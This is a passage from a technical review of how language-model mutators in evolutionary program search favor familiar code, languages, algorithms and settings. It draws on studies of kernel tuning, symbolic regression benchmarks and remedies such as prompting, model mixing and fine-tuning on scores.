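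The model never settled on names when the prompt emphasized them. Each round, renaming changed an average of about 20% of lines in the original files and 30% in those without comments. Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model treats several names as plausible and keeps switching among them. So the model can consistently prefer descriptive names without settling on one for each variable.

The rewriting rarely broke the code. For the 154 files with usable tests, the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The trends don't seem to depend on the model having memorized the files, because 17 files from projects created in 2025 or later showed similar ones. However, the main experiment used only one model, at a temperature of 0, which makes the output nearly deterministic. Nobody measured whether people found the rewritten code easier to read.

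The experiment shows that GPT-5.1 changes code in a fairly consistent direction when asked to make it readable. In evolutionary search, a mutator prompt that requests clean or well-structured code would probably introduce the same tendencies, whatever the evaluator measured. In the grid language, where the prompt asked only for a mutation, at least some chains kept a randomly generated structure for hundreds of steps, so part of the apparent preference for readable code may come from the prompt.

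### Default languages and familiar algorithms

Models also show preferences when they write new code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested which language they choose when the user does not specify one. The projects needed high performance, and programmers would normally consider C, C++ or Rust best for them, but the models still tended to write Python. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM preferred it for four of the five projects.

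This is direct evidence that models favor a familiar option even when another would suit the task better. But a program search normally fixes the language in advance, so a preference for one language would seldom affect it. Preferences among libraries or algorithms could matter more, because the user often leaves those choices to the mutator. The study also measured the models' first choices, with no evaluator to show that the Python version was too slow.

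The evidence that models favor textbook algorithms is less direct. The AlphaZero constant in Li and colleagues' evolved algorithms suggests that models reuse published designs, but selection influenced that result. Copilot's FizzBuzz solutions had similar structures, though a beginner's exercise like this has few sensible solutions. A more direct test would start neutral chains in Python from textbook and unusual algorithms that solve the same problem equally well, and count how often each kind turns into the other.

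Suppose each mutation turned an unusual algorithm into a textbook one 30% of the time, and a textbook algorithm into an unusual one 1% of the time. If every algorithm was one of these two kinds, the long-run share of textbook algorithms would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.01), or about 97%, by the formula that Griffiths and Kalish give for a two-state chain. If the two rates were equal, the share would be 50%, even if the model rewrote the program at almost every step. The direction of the changes would reveal a preference, but a count of different programs does not record it.

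### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for these preferences is frequency in the training data. A language model learns to predict text, so it gives a higher probability to patterns it has seen often. Standard algorithms, popular libraries and common names appear often in public code, while unusual solutions to the same problems are comparatively rare. A model that predicted this code perfectly would reproduce the imbalance.

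However, the amount of Python in public code may not fully explain the models' preference for it. According to *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, training on an even sample of GitHub code would lead models to use a more balanced mix of languages than they do. The researchers suspect that model developers add extra Python to the training data or encourage it during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They did not test either explanation.

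Post-training could strengthen a preference even if it rewards good answers, provided that it also slightly rewards typical ones. Suppose people rate a model's answers and, between two equally good programs, tend to favor the one that looks more familiar. Let p0(x) be the original model's probability of writing program x, and suppose the ratings add a bonus of c · ln p0(x) to its reward r(x). As described earlier, fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model tilts that model exponentially by the reward. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is proportional to

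p0(x) · exp((r(x) + c · ln p0(x)) / λ) = p0(x)^(1 + c/λ) · exp(r(x) / λ).

The bonus raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens the gap between common and rare programs. If c equals λ, the power is 2, so a textbook algorithm that was 10 times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes 100 times as likely. This calculation assumes that raters favor familiar code, which would have to be checked separately.

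A third influence is training on text that other models have written. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models for ten rounds, each time on text from the previous round. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and grammar became more regular, as research on human learners had led them to expect. They studied natural language, not code, and trained on far more model-written text than a developer would normally use. But if the same happens with code, common patterns could become more dominant as models write more of the public code that later models learn from.

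If these preferences come from training frequency, a model should favor common options roughly in proportion to how often they occur in its training data. If post-training adds to the effect, the model's preferences should be stronger after that stage than before it. Neither explanation easily accounts for the cycles in the grid language, because the model had probably seen very few programs in it. Those cycles seem to come from a more general tendency to answer the same request in the same way, which would affect unusual programs as well as familiar ones.

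## Whether the search follows a target away from familiar solutions

A preference that appears in a neutral chain matters to a user only if it lowers the score of the program the search returns. Researchers have tested models for such losses on graphics code, numerical problems and physics formulas whose best solutions are unusual. Models often did worse on these tasks than on familiar ones, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so a preference may explain only part of the loss.

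### A common and a rare language for graphics chips

Redko and colleagues asked three models to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They compared CUDA, a widely used language for such programs, with TVM IR, the internal code of the TVM compiler. TVM IR is much rarer in public code. In a check with two models, the probabilities for the next piece of text were also more spread out for TVM IR, with an average entropy 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as for CUDA.

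In each run, one model call wrote a kernel and another read the errors or timings and recommended changes, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested three models on two difficulty levels of a standard benchmark, each with its original input sizes and with much smaller ones, which makes 12 comparisons per language. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons for CUDA but fell in all 12 for TVM IR.

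The averages make familiarity look like a weaker explanation for this contrast. Average correctness rose from 34% to 45% for CUDA and fell from 56% to 43% for TVM IR. TVM IR, the rarer language, started well ahead because the tasks differed. For TVM IR, the model received a correct but slow program and had to speed it up. For CUDA, it had to translate a program from PyTorch, a Python library. Feedback could repair faulty translations, whereas every change to a correct program risked breaking it. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in formulation as well as language, so they cannot attribute the result to familiarity alone.

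A search with elitist selection would keep the working kernel from an early round and discard the broken ones that followed. The falling success rate therefore shows that the proposals got worse, but the final result would not necessarily be worse. The rarer language also did not always lead to slower code. At the small sizes, about half of the first-round TVM IR kernels were both correct and faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler, compared with at most 2% of the CUDA kernels.

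### Unusual input sizes

The experiment on input sizes is more informative because the language stays the same. Redko and colleagues compared the models' TVM IR kernels with those of MetaSchedule, a classical tuner that mutates a kernel, uses a statistical model to predict which variants will be fast, times the most promising ones, and updates the predictions. Both methods started from the same program. They performed about equally at the benchmark's original sizes. The experiment then used smaller sizes, with one matrix multiplication shrinking from 2,048 × 8,192 × 4,096 to 128 × 512 × 256. At these sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

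Redko and colleagues suggest that the models propose changes suited to the sizes they have seen most often. But MetaSchedule has advantages unrelated to familiarity. It searches a predefined space of program transformations, so it presumably avoids many of the errors a model can make when rewriting code. It also ran with its default settings, while the models had at most five rounds, so it may have tested many more variants.

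To test whether models take input size into account, the researchers had two models write CUDA kernels for three operations at ten sizes each. The prompts stated the size but put no limits on settings such as the number of threads. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. For another operation, about 80% of the kernels used 256 threads. Repeating the size at the end of the prompt, as the main target of the optimization, made no measurable difference.

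The researchers then held the algorithm fixed and timed other settings. The table compares some of these settings with the one the models used most often. For matrix multiplication, the three numbers are the dimensions of the blocks the kernel divides the work into.

| Operation and input size | Models' usual setting | Fastest setting | Slowdown from the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 32 × 512 | 256 threads | 64 threads | 1.01× |
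| Softmax, 256 × 4,096 | 256 threads | 256 threads | none |
| Softmax, 1,024 × 16,384 | 256 threads | 1,024 threads | 1.76× |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 × 32 | 32/32/32 | 16/8/64 | 1.03× |
| Matrix multiplication, 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 32/32/32 | 32/64/16 | 1.66× |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 2,048 × 4,096 | 32/32/32 | 64/64/64 | 1.68× |

The usual settings hurt performance substantially on large inputs but very little on small ones, so they are unlikely to explain MetaSchedule's advantage at small sizes. However, the comparison with MetaSchedule used a different language and many more kernels.

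The models also chose these settings without seeing any timings, so the slowdowns reflect their first proposals, not the outcome of a search. In a further experiment, Redko and colleagues supplied timings, fixed the CUDA code, and let one model, gpt-oss-120b, adjust only the numerical settings for 18 workloads, with 50 trials on each. A classical tuner, Optuna-TPE, searched the same options in as many trials and found the faster setting on 14 of the 18. On average, the model's best kernels took 8% longer than the tuner's for matrix multiplication and 23% longer for softmax.

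This is the study's clearest evidence of a disadvantage that persists despite feedback, because coding errors were impossible and both methods had the same budget. The model tried a much narrower range of most settings than the tuner did. For example, it never set one of the block dimensions above 132. But the narrow range could come from a habit of staying close to the best option found so far, rather than from a preference for familiar settings.

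### Numerical search with no familiar answer

Redko and colleagues observed the same tendency when no answer was more familiar than another. A model had to minimize an unknown function, given only the allowed range and the results of its earlier guesses. After 50 trials, they compared its best result with that of CMA-ES. The table shows averages across three models.

| Problems | Model better | CMA-ES better |
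|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions of two variables | 82 | 18 |
| 100 physical systems with two unknown parameters | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard test functions of two variables | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard test functions of five variables | 13 | 35 |

The models searched greedily. When shown ten random points and asked for five more, they always stepped out from the best point so far. Adding "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" to the prompt did not change this, even though Bayesian optimization is designed to explore uncertain regions.

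Greedy search suits the invented functions. Each one is the absolute value of a formula, so if the formula changes sign, a whole curve of points has the lowest possible value, zero. In the physical tasks, good answers are isolated, and a search that commits early can miss them. Longer runs didn't help the models catch up with CMA-ES on the five-variable functions. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 functions with a budget of 50 trials but on only 5 with 100, and gpt-oss-120b went from 11 to 9.

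*SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Language models often propose good first experiments, but their progress then tends to level off. Training a model on more than 100,000 runs of classical optimizers helped it keep improving, which suggests that the untrained models lacked a skill. A pair of numbers such as (0.57, 0.46) is neither conventional nor strange, so a model choosing such numbers can do worse than a classical method without preferring any kind of solution. The same weakness may be responsible when a model does badly on an unusual program.

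### Physics equations solved for another variable

Physics equations are a neater way to vary familiarity, because the same law can be written in several forms. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested systems that search for a formula to fit a table of data, a task called symbolic regression. Many earlier tests used equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which language models have often memorized. Shojaee and colleagues rearranged 100 of these equations to solve for a different variable.

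One of the originals gives the energy of an oscillator as

E = ¼ · m · (ω² + ω0²) · x²,

where m is the mass, x is the size of the swing, and ω and ω0 are two frequencies. Suppose the search must find ω instead. Multiplying by 4 and dividing by mx² gives 4E/(mx²) = ω² + ω0². Subtracting ω0² and taking the square root gives

ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω0²).

With m = 2, x = 2, ω0 = 1 and E = 20, the rearranged formula gives ω = √(80/8 − 1) = 3, and putting ω = 3 into the original equation returns an energy of 20. The rearranged formula is slightly shorter, with 14 parts to the original's 15 if we count every variable, constant and operation, but people seldom write the law that way.

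Shojaee and colleagues generated 471 rearranged equations and kept 111, discarding those much more complex than the originals. They then compared rearranged and original equations of equal complexity, averaging over all the systems they tested. Success rates were considerably lower on the rearranged equations, even when the equations had 15 parts or fewer.

The selection of problems exaggerates this gap. The researchers excluded rearranged equations that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could write down without seeing any data, and they describe no such filter for the original equations. This would remove some of the easiest problems from the rearranged set only. The size of the effect is unclear, because the researchers attribute every exclusion in their published count to unsolvable algebra or excess complexity.

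Rearranging an equation can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. One of the systems they tested, LLM-SR, evolves formulas as Python functions in a loop like FunSearch's. The model writes the form of the equation, and a separate routine fits the constants, starting with all of them at 1. At that starting point, the correct form for ω has

E/(mx²) − ω0² = ¼(ω² − 3ω0²)

under the square root. This is negative whenever ω² is less than 3ω0², and the routine discards a formula if its error is undefined. The search might therefore reject a formula of exactly the right form. The original equation for E has no such problem. A run of classical GP on both versions would show how much of the gap is due to difficulties like this, but the benchmark results don't include one.

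### Newer results on the rearranged equations

In the 2025 tests, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of exact recovery on the rearranged equations, 31.5%. That figure is no longer a good guide to what such systems can do. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) combined a language model with PySR, a GP system for finding formulas, and fitted far more of the equations accurately. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small models under a stricter error limit, including those of a rival system, Deliberate Evolution.

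| System | Language model | Criterion | Equations solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | GPT-4o-mini | Correct form | 31.5% |
| LaSR | GPT-4o-mini | Correct form | 6.3% |
| LLM-SR | GPT-4o-mini | Error within 10% at every test point | 39.6% |
| LaSR | GPT-4o-mini | Error within 10% at every test point | 50.5% |
| InsightSR | Qwen 3.5 27B | Error within 10% at every test point | 80.2% |
| A-SR | Llama 3.1 8B | Error within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points | 40.5% |
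| Deliberate Evolution | Qwen3 4B | Error within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points | 50.5% |

The criterion matters because the evaluator in these searches measures only how well a formula fits the data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *L2G-SR* that x − x³/6 closely approximates sin x near zero. At x = 0.5, the two differ by about 0.05%. A search that returns x − x³/6 when the true law is sin x has found the wrong law but lost almost no score. Exact recovery is therefore a poor measure of whether the mutator's preference lowers the evaluator's score.

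By that standard, LaSR did better than LLM-SR. LaSR also uses PySR, and most of its edits are random, with only a small share coming from the model. Its better result is what we would expect if random edits were less biased toward familiar forms. However, Shojaee and colleagues gave each system 1,000 model calls per problem, and random edits don't use any, so LaSR could test many more formulas.

By design, InsightSR's score includes the model's preferences as an explicit second objective. PySR penalizes complex formulas, and the model can lower the penalty for operations it rates as physically plausible and raise it for others. The model also suggests starting formulas and useful combinations of the input variables. Even so, the system recovered unusual forms such as −c√(1 − m²c⁴/E²). Ling and colleagues didn't run PySR alone on these equations, so it's unclear whether the model's guidance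 or the random search led to these results.

The rearranged equations may also be more familiar than their designers intended. According to Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 34.2% of them by direct generation, the same share as LLM-SR with the same model. *AutoSR* (2026) reports a system that found a correct form for all six of the rearranged equations it tried, in 6 to 16 minutes each. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) avoids this part of the benchmark because the equations may retain clues from the models' training data. A model that knows the original law can rearrange it to reach the best solution with only a short calculation.

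### A list of terms that needs no physics

The other part of LLM-SRBench adds invented terms to standard scientific equations. For example, a reaction-rate equation might contain kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* reports that LLM-SR and PySR alone each recovered the exact form of about 5% of these equations, while its own system recovered between 10% and 13%. So when part of the law was new, LLM-SR found the exact form no more often than PySR's random edits did.

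In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the model contributes to solving these problems. They made a library of generic terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and simple products, without using information about the subject. It contained 10, 30 or 60 terms, depending on the number of variables. Separately, they gave a language model a description of the problem and some features of the data. The model proposed 14 terms, and the software added at most 20 products.

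The same search then built a formula from each list, starting with the plain variables. In each of up to five rounds, it tried adding each term on the list in turn, refitted all the constants each time, and kept the term that reduced the error most. Yao and colleagues counted a task as solved if the error was below 1% on more than 95% of the test points. They ran each of the 129 tasks with four random seeds.

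| Source of the terms | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Generic library | 77.7% |
| Model | 49.8% |
| Model, with variable names and subject hidden | 41.1% |
| Generic library and model | 77.3% |
| Powers and simple products only | 27.5% |
| Powers, simple products and model | 58.1% |

The model's list did much worse than a library that anyone could write without knowing the subject. The library also achieved 254 of the model's 257 successes across the four seeds. The gap was largest for oscillators, where the library solved about 28 of 44 tasks and the model about 7. Knowledge of the subject did help the model, which solved fewer tasks when the researchers hid the names. That knowledge also made a large difference when the library lacked functions such as sines and exponentials, but the model added almost nothing when the library was complete.

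These results are compatible with a preference that lowers the score when the model is the only source of new terms, but the model may simply have been bad at guessing which terms the data required. The result for the combined list favors the head-start view, because adding the model's terms to the library did almost no harm. When familiar and generic terms were both available, selection by score usually chose well between them. But this search tried every term on the list in every round, whereas an evolutionary search might never try a term that the model rarely proposes.

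Yao and colleagues also ran classical GP, with a larger search budget, on 30 tasks that the library had failed to solve in an earlier run. Without a language model, it solved 16 to 21 of them in each of five runs. Yao and colleagues limit their conclusion to this benchmark and these search budgets, and do not claim that language models are generally unnecessary for finding formulas.

### A controlled evaluator swap

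None of these studies tests what happens to a program search when only the evaluator changes. When Redko and colleagues changed the language or the input size, the code in the prompt also changed. Solving an equation for ω instead of E gives the evaluator new data, but it also changes the problem description and the function the model has to complete. Yao and colleagues kept the evaluators and varied the source of the terms. The tests on invented functions come closest, because the prompt wording, model and budget stayed the same while the hidden function changed. But the candidates in those tests were pairs of numbers, and no solution was more familiar than another.

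A direct test would run the same search with two evaluators whose best programs are equally complex but unequally familiar. For example, each evaluator could reward formulas for matching a hidden target on the same positive values of a and b:

- familiar target: √(a·a + b·b), the length of a right triangle's longest side
- unfamiliar target: a·√(b·(a + b))

Both formulas use one square root, one addition, two multiplications, two a's and two b's. If GP draws these symbols with fixed probabilities, it is equally likely to grow either tree. It also visits the two trees equally often without selection, by the formula given earlier for subtree mutation.

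Even this match isn't perfect. Swapping the order of terms gives eight trees of the same size that compute the unfamiliar formula, but only two that compute the familiar one. The targets may also differ in how highly partly correct formulas score, which can greatly change how long the search takes. The experiment therefore needs many pairs of targets, most of them larger than these, and a GP control to measure how hard each target is for a mutator not trained on text.

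The procedure could be as follows:

1. Before the search, confirm that the model regards one target as more familiar, for instance by comparing the probabilities that a model with public weights assigns to the two formulas. Also check that it can write both correctly when someone describes them.
2. Use one prompt for both evaluators. It should ask for a variation of the parent program, use neutral variable names, and mention neither the goal nor the scores.
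3. Keep the rest of the search the same, as in any fair evaluator swap, along with the random seeds and the number of proposals.
4. Repeat everything with subtree mutation in place of the model.
5. Record the best score throughout each run, the number of proposals needed to reach the target, and the program that the search returns if it fails.

Let S(m, e) be the average best score that mutator m reaches with evaluator e after a given number of proposals. The cost of an unfamiliar target for that mutator is

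C(m) = S(m, familiar) − S(m, unfamiliar),

and the part due to the language model is C(model) − C(GP). Suppose a perfect fit scores 1, and after 1,000 proposals the model averages 0.99 on familiar targets and 0.88 on unfamiliar ones, while GP averages 0.80 and 0.77. The model's cost is 0.11 and GP's is 0.03, which leaves 0.08 that the difficulty of the targets doesn't explain.

If the model only gives the search a head start, longer runs should close this gap. If its preference acts as a second objective, the gap should persist at any practical run length, and failed runs should tend to end at familiar formulas. A failed run that ends at an unfamiliar formula would instead suggest a weakness in the search. Scores near the maximum can differ only slightly, so it is also useful to count the proposals needed to reach each target.

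Researchers already run program searches with most of these controls. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares seven ways of producing control programs for mobile networks. All seven used the same model, task prompt, evaluator and final selection rule, with ten runs of 64 proposals each. A test of retargeting would instead keep the search procedure fixed and vary the evaluator. With 20 pairs of targets, two mutators and ten seeds, the test would take 800 runs. At 1,000 proposals per run, the 400 runs that use a language model would need 400,000 samples, fewer than FunSearch used for its published results.

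## Whether the preference can be measured, weakened or redirected

The remaining test of a second objective is whether users can readily change or remove the mutator's preference. Researchers have tried many ways of changing what a language model proposes during a search, usually to improve scores. A remedy can change the baseline distribution π0 or the selection strength β in the formula f(x) + (1/β) · ln π0(x). It can also change which programs the search can reach, for example by banning some.

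### Asking for different edits

The easiest remedy is to change the instruction, which shifts the baseline distribution. Wording had a large effect on neutral chains, and *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect in a search with scores. The paper's system, LLaMEA, evolves complete optimization algorithms. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code, and the evaluator scored each algorithm on how quickly it found low values of ten standard test functions. One prompt read "Refine and simplify the selected algorithm to improve it." Another asked for a new algorithm unlike the earlier ones, and a third told the model what percentage of the code to change.

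The instructions affected the code roughly as expected. Under the "simplify" prompt, programs stayed about the same length or got shorter, while under the "new algorithm" prompt their length rose and fell sharply. The best of the six versions used both prompts and kept a single parent, always the best algorithm found so far. Another version used the same two prompts but kept four parents and replaced them all every round, and it did worse.

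So the selection rule mattered as well as the wording. The two versions also differed in how many edits they could accumulate. Each run produced 100 algorithms, so the single-parent version could make up to 99 successive edits, while the version with four parents and 12 offspring per round had only eight rounds. Van Stein and colleagues ran each version only five times, with one model, and most versions varied a lot between runs. They measured code length and how the algorithms searched, but not whether the model moved away from textbook methods.

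A user also has to notice a preference before writing an instruction against it. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, searched for programs that fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. They saw that some candidates relied too heavily on random search, and wrote an instruction discouraging edits that reduced a program to random search. The search then settled three previously unknown values. Of the seven programs that reached a proven maximum, three still used random changes, but combined them with a repair step. Bhan and colleagues don't report a run without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

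A ban is stricter than an instruction because it limits which programs the search can reach. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for new ways to train agents by trial and error. The search excluded the field's standard mechanisms, and the resulting algorithms still performed competitively on several benchmarks after further tuning. A model can therefore write working alternatives when the usual answer is unavailable. But a ban covers only the conventions that someone thought to list, and it lowers the best possible score if the best program needs one of them.

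### Controlling the size of an edit

Instructions such as "make a small change" are vague, and a small change to the text of a program can completely change what it does. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2027) trained a mutator to make changes of a requested size, measured by behavior. The programs are trading rules that take in market data every hour and give four yes-or-no signals for opening and closing positions. The distance between two programs is the share of hours in which their signals differ. Changes below about 17% count as low, those above about 47% as high, and the rest as medium.

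The mutator is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It edits a plain-English description of the trading rule and then translates the result into code. Siper and colleagues first trained it on examples of edits labeled with their measured size. They then gave it pairs of edits to the same parent and trained it to prefer the one closer to the requested size. In this second stage, they did not consider which edit earned more money.

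The experiment compared seven mutators in 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each. Each mutator ran once for every combination of three selection rules, three markets and four random seeds. The score was the Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to how much they vary. The table shows four of the mutators. "Search progress" is the area under the curve of the best score so far, so it is higher when a search finds good programs early.

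| Mutator | Correlation of requested and actual size | Search progress | Average score on later, unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the words "low", "medium" and "high" | 0.018 | 437 | −0.06 |
| Model trained on edits of measured size | 0.310 | 528 | 0.48 |
| Same model after the second training stage | 0.824 | 751 | 0.45 |
| Random edits to the code | not applicable | 570 | 0.35 |

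Training gave control over the size of edits, which the words alone had not, and also changed the kinds of edit. Adjustments to numerical settings made up 86% of edits at low strength and less than 1% at high strength, where the model more often replaced market indicators, reversed comparisons or restructured the rule. The model therefore has a different baseline distribution for each strength, and the user can choose among them. Better control made the search faster but did not improve the average score on unseen data.

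Controlling the size of a change does not control its direction. To make the training examples, Siper and colleagues took trading rules with high Sharpe ratios, damaged them with random edits, and reversed the sequence. Each example teaches the model to move from a worse rule toward one of the original high-Sharpe rules. If a new evaluator rewarded something else, such as trading as rarely as possible, asking for a large change would still produce one, but probably in a direction learned from the old examples.

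### Mixing models and rejecting repeats

Using several models as mutators replaces one baseline distribution with a mixture. Suppose one of four models proposes a useful edit with probability 2^−10 and the other three never do. If the search chooses a model at random each time, each proposal has a 2^−12 chance of being that edit, so finding it takes 4,096 proposals on average. That is four times as many as the right model would need alone, but a search using only one of the other three would never produce the edit.

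Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested mixtures of language models on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They used two GPT models and two Claude models. The search sorts programs into cells by their length, how long they survive and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best program in each cell. A mixed team of four models filled 80.6% of the cells, compared with 59.0% for four copies of the same model and 63.0% for a single copy. All three setups used about the same total number of model calls.

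The models seemed to favor different programs. When a copy of GPT-5.2 received the winning programs of the other models, 45% of them landed in cells it had left empty, compared with 9% when the winners came from other copies of GPT-5.2. Whether mixing models improved the best single program was less clear. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best program beat or tied 85% of a set of human-written opponents in the mixed team and 82.5% in the same-model team, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

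Donaghy and Rastogi report conflicting results for a combined measure of variety and quality. In a table, they give the mixed team the highest final score (45.90, against 29.85 and 20.46), but in a figure caption they put the same-model teams ahead. Either way, mixing models can't weaken a preference they all share, such as one learned from human code.

Another remedy is to filter the model's proposals. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a search that converts each program into a list of numbers representing its content, and rejects a proposal if its similarity to an existing program exceeds 0.95. On a circle-packing task, this filter improved results substantially, but also asking a language model to judge novelty added little.

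Rejecting near-copies of earlier programs raises the share of new programs but doesn't change the model's preferences among them. Suppose 90% of proposals are near-copies, 9.99% are new but conventional programs, and 0.01% are unusual. Filtering raises the share of unusual programs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but new conventional ones are still 999 times as common. That ratio falls later, once the search has tried most of the conventional options. The filter saves evaluations but not model calls, and it could reject a useful change to a single number because the text is nearly identical to an earlier program's.

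Users can also change the selection strength. Stronger selection reduces the mutator's influence in the formula, but in practice it can leave the search stuck with too few starting points. In the same circle-packing task, the search made quick early gains and then stalled when it always built on the best program, but it kept improving when it merely favored good parents. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the number of programs the search stores. A store of 70 programs could make faster progress in short runs, but a store of up to 10,000 gave better results in runs of more than about 20,000 programs.

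### Changing what the model writes

A user can change the task so that the model's preferences matter less. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) has the model write three functions: one creates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one disturbs a solution by an adjustable amount. A classical method called basin-hopping then runs the search by repeatedly disturbing the best solution, improving the result, and keeping it if it is at least as good.

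The search can reach different solutions because the model no longer has to write a complete optimizer in one program. One task was to pack 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, the new system reached an outer side length of 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 for a system in which the model wrote the whole program. AlphaEvolve's earlier result was 3.9301. The evolved functions also worked for other numbers of hexagons, whereas the best complete program produced overlapping hexagons in those cases.

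The model's habits persisted in the parts it still wrote. Kravatskiy and colleagues note that generated programs tend to rely on off-the-shelf routines such as L-BFGS-B, a common optimization method better suited to smooth problems than to packing. When a human expert replaced L-BFGS-B with SLSQP, softened the initial penalties and loosened some limits, the side length for 23 hexagons fell from 5.4848 to 5.4000. The familiar routine seems to have worsened the result without being removed by selection, but the expert made all three changes together, and SLSQP is a standard routine too. The search had also evolved the program only for 11 hexagons, where the expert's edits made no visible difference.

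Researchers can also rewrite the task to take advantage of the preference. In the walking-robot experiments by Lehman and colleagues, programs could have described each robot directly as a table of joints and muscles. They found that the model made more useful edits when programs instead called ordinary Python methods to add each part, because this looked more like the code it had learned from. This made the programs more conventional while the robots stayed as unfamiliar as before, so a preference for conventional code need not prevent unconventional results if someone finds a suitable way to write them.

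### Training the mutator on the scores

The most direct way to change the baseline distribution is to train the model during the search. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues collected the edits their search had accepted and trained the mutator to predict them. The search accepted an edit if it produced a better robot of an existing type or the first of a new type, so the training rewarded variety as well as speed. The trained mutator wrote more edits that ran without errors, and searches using it found better robots and more types of robot. Preliminary tests of further training rounds showed diminishing returns.

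Later systems also learn from failures. EvoTune, presented in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), alternates between a FunSearch-style search and training. After every 3,200 proposals, it pairs better and worse programs that the model wrote in response to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better program relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Over 22,400 proposals and ten random seeds, this improved the best programs for all three small models on all three tasks. For bin packing with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gap between the 50 best programs and a theoretical bound fell from 4.35 to 3.73. The comparison does not count the extra computing power used for training.

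Surina and colleagues also checked whether training changed the variety of programs. EvoTune found more programs with distinct scores than the search without training did. This suggests that training did not make the model repeat one good answer, but programs with different scores may differ only in a constant. They also plotted numerical representations of the programs. With both methods, the programs moved away from the starting function in clusters. The plots don't show whether training made the algorithms less conventional.

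ThetaEvolve trains the model on the scores of the programs it writes, with penalties for broken programs and for repeating any program already in the store. In one task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to pack 26 circles into a square, and the score was the sum of their radii. It averaged 2.35 after 200 rounds with training and 2.10 after 600 rounds without it. On another task, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for using the right format and changing the program. This did no better than leaving the model untrained, so the gains came from training on the scores.

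*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem for about $500. Its method, TTT-Discover, gives extra weight to the best-scoring attempts instead of raising the average score, because the user needs only one excellent solution. The table compares it with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. The mathematical problem is to split a range of numbers into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The other task is to speed up a program for a graphics chip. Lower values in the table are better for both tasks.

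| Method | Bound on the overlap | Running time on an H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1,371 microseconds |
| Best of 25,600 untrained attempts | 0.380906 | 5,390 microseconds |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1,161 microseconds |

Training made much more difference to the graphics program, though part of the gain may come from reusing earlier solutions, which the independent attempts could not do. In mathematics, the form of the solution also changed, from a symmetric construction with 95 pieces, AlphaEvolve's best, to an asymmetric one with 600.

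The programs stayed fairly conventional. The organizers of the graphics competition judged the winning strategy to be similar to the best human strategies but better executed. On a second graphics task, the fastest programs relied mainly on PyTorch's standard compiler, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry. These results suggest that training on scores mostly makes a model better at using known techniques. That may be the right response to these evaluators if known techniques work best.

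None of these studies ran neutral chains from both textbook and unusual algorithms before and after training. The evidence so far shows that users can change the size, variety and quality of a model's edits, but not that they can remove its preference for familiar algorithms.

### What a trained mutator carries into the next task

Training on one evaluator can create a new second objective. Suppose a model with original probabilities p0(x) is trained on the old evaluator f, with a penalty of strength λ for leaving the original model. By the fine-tuning formula given earlier, it then writes program x with probability proportional to

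p0(x) · exp(f(x)/λ).

Now the user installs a new evaluator g and keeps the trained model. If we assume for simplicity that the model's proposals don't depend on the parent, the search visits x with a frequency proportional to

p0(x) · exp(f(x)/λ) · exp(βg(x)).

As in the original derivation, the program it visits most often is the one that maximizes

g(x) + f(x)/(βλ) + (1/β) · ln p0(x).

The old goal is now an explicit part of what the search optimizes. With β = 100 and λ = 0.05, each point of the old score counts for 0.2 points of the new one. If one program scores 0.01 lower than another on the new evaluator but 0.1 higher on the old one, the search will visit it about 2.7 times as often. The original preference also remains. The training methods above differ from this simple case in detail, but they all make the model more likely to produce programs that suit the old evaluator.

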